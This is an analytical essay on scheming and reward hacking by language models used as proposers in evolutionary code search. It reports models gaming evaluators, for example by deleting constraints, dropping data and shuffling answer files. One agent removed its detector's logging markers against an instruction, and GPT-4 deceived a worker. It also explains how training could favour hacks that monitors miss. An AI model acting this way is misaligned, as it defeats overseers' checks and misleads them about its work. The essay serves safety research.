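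It is less clear that the models were being strategic. Järviniemi and colleagues divided the 12 features of their simulated workplaces into six that should matter to an agent with an aim, such as a threat to replace it, and six that should not, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups predicted unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. More capable models did not generally respond more to the strategic features, though there was some evidence that they did respond more to conflicts between their goals and people's.

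If a proposer's behaviour depends this much on incidental features, it is unlikely to reflect a plan spread over many edits. But a mutation prompt with no goals or threats can still contain incidental wording that changes what the model does.

### The case against the scheming experiments

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced impressive anecdotes but collapsed when the researcher Herbert Terrace found in his recordings that trainers had been unintentionally prompting the signs. They think scheming research similarly relies on anecdotes, lacks controls, has unclear theory, and credits models with more intention than the results support.

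In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser. They also question the stories used to frame test tasks. A model told to answer as many questions as possible but also to shut itself down has conflicting instructions, and if it sometimes ignores the second, it seems to be resisting shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, but this would not cause alarm.

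Defenders reply that some of the experiments need no controls. If developers claim that a model never blackmails anyone, one case of blackmail refutes the claim, however contrived the story. They also defend describing models in terms of aims and beliefs, because even if a model is only playing a character, users deal with that character, so its aims matter. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) concedes that the experiments are unrealistic and often lack hypotheses, but still finds the behaviour concerning and proposes collecting incidents from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues responded to the criticism by registering their plans in advance.

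The defence of single cases is sound within limits, but it helps less with mutation operators. A case of blackmail shows that a model can blackmail someone when a prompt supplies a goal, a victim and an email account. Someone running an evolutionary search needs to know how often anything comparable happens when the prompt contains a sorting function, and the missing controls matter a great deal for estimating that.

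The dispute over characters also affects what aims a model might have when it sees only a program. If a model takes its aims from the role in its prompt, a prompt containing only two functions and an empty header gives it almost no role, and AlphaEvolve's example prompt gives it only that of an expert software developer. If the model's usual character persists in every prompt, any aims it has would persist too. Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which behaved well in chat and badly inside a code template, suggest a third possibility, that a code-like prompt may bring out a character that did not appear in chat.

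### What would scheming require of a proposer?

Drawing on Apollo Research's work, Ruan and colleagues list three preconditions for scheming. The model must tend to pursue goals consistently, know how people are monitoring it, and be able to see scheming as a useful strategy. For a model called thousands of times on small tasks, it is more convenient to ask whether it has a lasting aim, knowledge of its situation, an opportunity to act on that aim, and continuity between samples.

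An aim in a frozen model's weights persists across calls, because every call uses the same weights. It is unclear whether current models have such aims. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the prompt stated an aim, and mutation prompts normally don't state one. An aim could also persist in the text that a search stores, such as AlphaEvolve's evolving instructions, but anyone could read it there.

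A proposer can infer at most part of its situation. It can usually infer that its code will be scored and can sometimes guess the inputs, but it has little evidence about where the program will run or who will read it. A user who attaches a description of a company's data centre supplies much of the missing information.

A model's opportunity to act on a hidden aim depends on the program it is given. If the aim concerns the outside world, a bin-packing function offers almost no opportunity, while a file that controls access to a database or trains another model offers more.

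Of these requirements, continuity seems the hardest for a frozen proposer without memory to meet. An aim that took several steps would have to persist across separate samples that share no memory.

### How unlikely is a plan in several steps?

Suppose an aim requires *k* separate changes to a program. None of them affects the score, and the program doesn't serve the aim until all of them are in place. If each change occurs independently with probability *p*, the chance that *k* particular edits make all of them is *p*^*k*. If *p* is 1%, the chance for three changes is one in a million.

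That figure is too low for most searches, because the changes don't have to come in a fixed order or in consecutive edits. If a lineage has *n* edits, each edit has a chance *p* of making each missing change, and changes persist once made, the chance that the final program contains all *k* is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*k*.

Later edits may also remove an unscored change by accident. The last column below assumes a very long lineage in which each edit has an 8% chance of removing a given change. All figures use a *p* of 1%.

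| Changes needed | *k* particular edits | Lineage of 6 edits | Lineage of 100 edits | Very long lineage with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.9% | 63% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.34% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 25% | 0.14% |

Pelleriti and colleagues found a median of six edits for winning programs on mathematical problems, so the third column is probably the most realistic. In that column, a three-step plan would succeed about once in 5,000 runs, even if the model made each change in one proposal out of 100.

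A larger search improves the odds of selecting a rare exploit that scores well, but it doesn't improve these odds. A million proposals may include a program with all three unscored changes, but selection doesn't favor that program over any other, so the user is no more likely to take it.

### Copies with the same dispositions

The argument assumes that the changes are independent, and samples from one frozen model are not independent in the relevant sense. If the model has a hidden aim, every sample comes from a model with that aim. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a given model has a disposition to make such changes, in which case it makes each one half the time when it gets the chance. Otherwise it never makes them. The average rate is 0.5%, and treating three changes as independent gives 0.005³, or about one in eight million. The correct figure for three particular edits is

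0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.125%,

which is 10,000 times as high. In general, if *q* is the model's unknown rate, the average of *q*^*k* is at least as large as the average of *q* raised to the power *k*, and the gap widens as *k* grows.

Nearly all of the uncertainty in this example is about whether the model has the disposition, rather than luck. Running the search again with the same model would give little protection, because a model with the disposition would have it in every run. Using several models helps more. If three models share the edits equally and only one has the disposition, that model's chance of supplying all three changes falls from 12.5% to about 0.5%. Its chance of supplying a single change falls only from 50% to 17%.

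### Text that passes from one sample to the next

The parent program also weakens the argument, because it connects samples that have no memory. A model that reads a program with one change already in it could recognise an unfinished piece of work and continue it. If the first change has a probability *p* and each later one has a higher probability *c*, because the earlier changes are visible, the chance for *k* particular edits becomes

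*p* × *c*^(*k* − 1).

If *p* is 1% and *c* is 50%, the chance of three changes is 0.25% instead of one in a million, and most of the remaining improbability comes from the first change.

The size of *c* depends on how much text the search passes on to later samples, and AlphaEvolve passes on far more than FunSearch. But the people running the search can read everything a later sample reads, because their logs contain the complete prompt, although they may not understand it.

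A high value of *c* wouldn't prove that a model was carrying out a plan either. Models tend to continue what they read, so a proposer that finds half of a pattern in a program may complete it, just as it might add a second progress message to match the first. Imitation of this kind could assemble something harmful over several samples, even if the model didn't intend it in any of them.

### An aim that needs only one change

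Every obstacle in the last three parts concerns plans with several steps, so the continuity argument doesn't apply to an aim that needs only one unscored change. Such an aim requires no memory, no cooperation between samples and no message in the parent program. If the model makes the change in 1% of edits, the winning program has about a 6% chance of containing it after six edits. At 0.01%, the chance is about 0.06%, or one run in 1,700.

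This is a strong argument against considering a model safe just because it has no memory. The other requirements remain, though, and one becomes harder to meet, because a single change has to work the first time, without feedback, in a setting that the model has mostly had to guess.

A deliberate single change would also be very hard to tell from an accident. Models often write insecure code that passes its tests, with no sign of an aim. Suppose 5% of winning programs contain an accidental flaw and 0.01% a deliberate one. Then about 500 of every 501 flaws would be accidental. A deliberate flaw may do more damage, because it would be placed where it mattered, while accidental flaws fall wherever the model's habits put them. Checking programs for flaws is worthwhile either way.

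### Has anyone tested scheming in a mutation loop?

None of the scheming experiments described here placed a model in an evolutionary loop. They tested models in conversations or as agents with tools, and measured their behaviour within a single session. Ruan and colleagues suggest future work on behaviour that persists across sessions and on covert strategies that pass from one agent to another, which are the nearest equivalents to a plan that passes through parent programs.

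Researchers could measure the unknown quantities in the calculations above without running a whole search. They could send a model recorded mutation prompts, with and without a stated goal that conflicts with the user's, and count how often its edits include an unscored change that serves the goal. The prompts without a goal would give an estimate of *p* under normal conditions. To estimate *c*, they could use pairs of parent programs that differ only in whether an earlier change is present. They would need a second set of pairs with a harmless change, such as half of a naming scheme, to measure how much of *c* is imitation. If the model completed harmful and harmless patterns equally often, imitation would explain both.

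## When is the model no longer only a mutation operator?

The case against scheming by a proposer depends on the proposer having no tools, no memory, no view of the evaluator, and no way to change the search itself. Newer systems supply some of these, usually because they lead to better programs. A proposer may rewrite a whole file, read the evaluator, use tools, edit programs that are themselves agents, or train on the search's scores. Each change makes more propensity findings apply, and a system can make any one change without the others.

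### From small edits to whole files

When a model returns a whole file instead of a diff, a line of the old program survives only if the model writes it again. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that whole-file rewrites led to significantly more frequent and subtler reward hacking than edits confined to part of the file did.

In one of its examples, the task was to place language models on processors, and the original file stored the processors' memory limit in a variable. Given the whole file to edit, the model deleted that variable. The program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In another example, the task was to send data to several destinations, and the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses routes. Given the whole file, it wrote a program that cut the cost by 90% by leaving some of the data unsent.

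Chance could explain part of the increase, as it could in the cache-eviction search. Suppose a constraint depends on five lines, and a model that rewrites the whole file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally damaging each line. Over 100 rewrites, it would have a 39% chance of breaking the constraint. Diffs that can't reach those five lines would never break it. Leaving out code would not have been enough to catch the error, but GPT-5, one of the two models in the study, tends to write code that handles unusual conditions anyway.

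Where the constraints are matters more than how much the model rewrites. FunSearch's model also writes every line of its function, but it can't change the fixed outline around that function. Marking code as off limits in comments isn't enough, since the cache-eviction search changed code marked that way. Restricting edits also can't enforce a requirement that nobody has written down. On a load-balancing problem in *Let the Barbarians In*, the model achieved an even load by giving zero weight to 97% of the components it was supposed to balance. The researchers then added a rule that every component must get at least one copy.

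Findings about agents that edit tests or delete safeguards start to apply once the file the model rewrites contains tests or safeguards. The evidence that rewrites increase hacking comes from case studies and doesn't include rates. A controlled comparison would give one model the same problem and evaluator, vary only the type of edit, and count the hacks.

### Sight of the evaluator

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of guidance on AlphaEvolve, recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see. A model that reads the scoring code can look for untested inputs and unchecked conditions. Without the code, the model can only guess at these gaps from the task description and the scores, or exploit one by accident.

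The guidance also recommends several checks on the programs. One rejects any program that uses language features for inspecting or controlling the system it runs on. Programs run on the evaluator's machine, so they may be able to read files that are hidden from the model. Another check confirms that code outside the editable region is unchanged, which would have caught the deletion in the long cache-eviction run. Running a program twice on the same input exposes scores that depend on luck. An unusually short running time suggests that the program has stored the answers instead of computing them. Users should also test the winning program on held-out data.

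Unlike these checks, one other piece of advice depends on the model. Suppose the objective is *S* − *wV*, where *V* counts violations of a rule. If one violation raises *S* by 5, breaking the rule raises the objective whenever *w* is below 5. Google Cloud advises users to raise *w* substantially and, if violations continue, to state in the problem description that solutions that break the rule are invalid whatever they score. That statement doesn't change the evaluator's scores, so it can help only if the model follows instructions.

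Google Cloud reports no experiments to support this advice. The best controlled evidence on visibility comes from ImpossibleBench, where hiding the tests cut successful cheating by coding agents to nearly zero. The effect may be smaller in an evolutionary search, because scores reveal information about the hidden tests over many rounds, and selection can keep an exploit that the model never recognised. When the prompt includes the evaluator's code, measured rates of cheating on visible tests become much more relevant.

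### Tools and the files around the program

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, replaced the single model call with a coding agent session. Their system, Vesper, gives each agent its own copy of a project that contains the program and the evaluation code. The agent has up to an hour to read files, run the evaluator, study errors and revise its work before submitting a program. In some versions, it can also query a database of earlier attempts, which includes notes on what other agents tried.

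An agent with this much access has more ways to cheat, and a single program with an inflated score could dominate the choice of parents. Vesper therefore has a second agent read each program after the evaluator scores it. If this agent judges that a program exploits the evaluator instead of solving the problem, the search never uses that program as a parent.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, where the worst cheating is easy to recognise. The circles' areas can't add up to more than 1, the area of the square, so the sum of the radii *r* can't exceed

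√(26 × Σ*r*²) ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

They compared Vesper with OpenEvolve, which calls the model once per proposal and gives it no tools. The table covers the versions without access to the database, each with two runs and the same budget of tokens:

| System | Model | Second agent | Programs per run | Share rejected as hacks | Highest accepted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper | gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.636 |
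| Vesper | gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452 | not measured | over 10 billion |
| Vesper | gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.627 |
| Vesper | gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | not measured | 2.636 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.2-codex | No | 1,510 | not measured | 2.541 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 1,487 | not measured | 2.481 |

When agents could query the database, 16.6% of gpt-5.2-codex's programs were rejected as hacks. The weaker model still had none. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because at a rate of 7.8%, only about one run in 3,600 would have no hacks among 101 independent proposals. But two models from one company on one problem can't establish a trend, and Gabor and colleagues found no such trend in EvilGenie. The second agent also ran on gpt-5.1-codex-mini, so when it checked the weaker proposer's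 programs, it may have had the same blind spots as the proposer. It probably didn't miss anything blatant, since that proposer earned no impossible scores even without the second agent.

gpt-5.2-codex never earned an impossible score in about 3,000 single-call OpenEvolve proposals, but it scored over ten billion when working as an agent. That fits the idea that access to tools and files made the most extreme hacks possible. However, the two systems were built separately and differ in much besides tools, so this isn't a controlled test. Also, no one counted hacks with believable scores in the OpenEvolve runs.

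The final scores don't show that the second agent improved the search. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, but in the runs without the database, that model's best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the second agent. The weaker model did slightly worse with it, perhaps because the checks used up tokens. In the unchecked runs, they discarded every score above 3. On most problems nobody knows the maximum in advance to set such a cutoff, so a second agent would be more useful.

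Findings about coding agents apply most directly to a proposer like Vesper's. It can edit tests, as Claude models did in ImpossibleBench, or search the disk for a solution, as most of Gui's models did. The database provides some of the memory that a multi-step plan would need, although people can read the database too.

Vesper's agents still submit a program at the end of a session, and the search controls what happens to it. Fully autonomous agents can do much more than submit programs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A proposer without tools can investigate a scorer only by submitting programs and reading whatever scores the search returns.

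### Programs that are themselves agents

In most program searches, the language model is used only during the search. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved programs that call a language model themselves. Each program is a coding agent written in Python that calls a frozen model and has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the search picks an agent from an archive, and that agent adds a new feature to its own code based on its benchmark logs. The search then tests the resulting agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

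The parent is therefore both the program that changes and the mutation operator that changes it. In the notation *x* ~ *g*(*X*), *g* differs from one generation to the next even though the model's weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this change in *g* contributes by running a second search in which the original agent made all the modifications. Progress in that search soon tapered off. This controlled comparison measured ability rather than any of the four propensities. In both searches, the agents had no control over the archive or the choice of parents.

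Another experiment with the same system produced a clear case of reward hacking. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without running anything, then reported that all the tests had passed. To detect this, the agents' code logged special markers whenever the model really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding this and, once it had no imitations, up to a second point for using tools in every call. The search ran for 150 rounds and averaged each agent's score over three tasks.

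One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried several remedies, such as deleting an imitated tool call from the text when no tool had run. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the logging of the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find even though the underlying problem remained.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, so the agent that removed the markers couldn't read how the detector worked. It could have inferred that the markers mattered from the instruction to leave them alone. The new code recorded the same information in a different format, which a comment described as a "structured format instead of text markers", so the edit looks like ordinary tidying. Breaking an explicit instruction is stronger evidence about the model than the missing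 slice in the cache-eviction search, but this is a single observed case and doesn't establish intent. Zhang and colleagues add that such hacking was more frequent when the checking functions were visible, which supports Google Cloud's advice, but they give no rates.

The evaluator in this experiment relied on code the agents could edit. In an ordinary search, the evaluator can measure a program from outside, but an agent's own logs are often the easiest record of what it did. Anyone who evolves agents therefore needs to collect those logs with code the agents can't change.

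In this kind of search, propensity findings apply both to the agent that makes the edits, which has tools and reads its own logs, and to the finished program, which calls a language model every time someone uses it. An evolved coding assistant could flatter its users or cheat on their tests long after the search has ended. Rates measured on the first agent may not hold for its descendants, because the search keeps rewriting the scaffold.

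Replacing the model wouldn't necessarily undo the search's changes to the code. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their best evolved agent, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the starting agent. The improvements were in the scaffold, so they carried over to a model that wasn't used in the search. A missing safeguard would presumably carry over too. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents their system produced.

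### Proposers that train on the search's scores

A frozen model is no more likely to write an exploit from a given prompt late in a search than at the start. If the search also trains the model on the scores, selection changes the model's tendencies as well as the population. The transmission term in the Price equation, which describes the effect of the model's edits, then changes in response to what selection has favoured.

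Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model while it works on a single problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, generates 512 proposals, adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely, and repeats this 50 times. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average reward, but here only the best solution matters. The training therefore gives a proposal with score *R* the weight

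e^(β*R*) / E[e^(β*R*)],

where E is the average over proposals from the same starting point. A larger β concentrates the training on the highest scores. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

Training could quickly make a rare exploit common. If a model writes an exploit in 0.1% of proposals and each training step raises the odds by 20%, the exploit would appear in about 90% of proposals after 50 steps. A frozen model given the same prompts would still write it 0.1% of the time. Training can also reinforce unscored habits. If the best programs happen to share one, such as leaving out a safeguard, the model becomes more likely to repeat it along with whatever earned the score.

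*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters trained specifically as a mutation operator for machine learning programs. It learned to draft, improve, repair, and combine programs, first from 26,259 examples and then through reinforcement learning on its programs' scores. In a controlled comparison of ability using the same search loop, it won medals on 61% of 22 competition tasks on average, compared with 39% for the model it started from.

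In the same project, rewards on difficult tasks levelled off at a very low value during training, and the researchers found that the models were reward hacking. Typically, a model shuffled the sample answer file supplied with a task and submitted it. This happened mainly with smaller models in early experiments, whereas in Vesper only the stronger of two models hacked, so capability alone evidently doesn't determine how much a proposer hacks.

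A search with a frozen model would probably discard a shuffled file, but training the model can reinforce shuffling. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds once in 20 tries and earns 0.6 when it does, an average of 0.03, while a shuffled file always earns 0.05. A search that keeps the best program would drop the shuffled file as soon as one honest attempt succeeded, whereas training on average reward would push the model towards shuffling.

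Giving more weight to the best proposals helps, and *Frontis-MA1* uses a version of this method. Under its rule for setting β, a program that beat 63 tied others would get about 31% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under equal weighting. But this helps only when a group contains an honest success. If one proposal in 20 were an honest success, 44% of groups of 16 would contain none, and the shuffled file would be the best result in any of those groups where it appeared. The method would also give extra weight to an exploit that outscored every honest program.

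The researchers therefore had a second model, o3-mini, check each program before it ran. If o3-mini detected reward hacking, the program didn't run and the proposer received a reward of −0.5. If o3-mini misses a share *m* of hacks, a hack that earns *h* when missed has an average reward of

*mh* − 0.5(1 − *m*).

With honest attempts worth 0.03 on average, a shuffled file worth 0.05 would have a higher expected reward only if o3-mini missed more than 96% of such files. A hack worth 1 would have a higher expected reward if o3-mini missed more than 35% of such hacks. Training would then favour the kinds of hack that o3-mini tends to miss, whether or not the model was trying to deceive it. *Frontis-MA1* does not report hacking rates before or after this change.

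Training a proposer in one search can also affect how it performs in later ones. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the circle-packing problem for 150 steps, then used it as a frozen proposer. It improved programs faster than the original model, reached a better score, and did better on average on problems it hadn't trained on. A model rewarded only for correctly formatted replies did slightly worse than the original, so the gains came from more than learning to write valid diffs. The comparisons were controlled, and the main experiments used three random seeds, but none measured a propensity such as reward hacking.

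In ThetaEvolve, however, Wang and colleagues trained the model against returning to earlier programs by giving a negative reward to any reply that repeated a stored one. The same approach could discourage other habits that an automatic check can detect reliably.

Some systems train one model and leave another frozen. In *PACEvolve++* (2026), a small model learns which directions to try while a larger, unchanged model writes the code. An audit of only the larger model would miss any tendencies the smaller one had acquired. In *HarnessTTT* (2026), a proposer learns to write the code that directs a frozen model. With the same number of attempts, training the proposer gave better results sooner than training the model it directed.

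Findings about how training changes behaviour apply to trained proposers but not to frozen ones. The most worrying come from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned to cheat on tests during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in other situations. Whether a trained proposer could spread such behaviour depends partly on whether developers reuse its weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues need only one good solution, so they could delete the model afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could use this kind of training when preparing models for general use. A learned tendency to exploit evaluators could then reach people who never ran a search.
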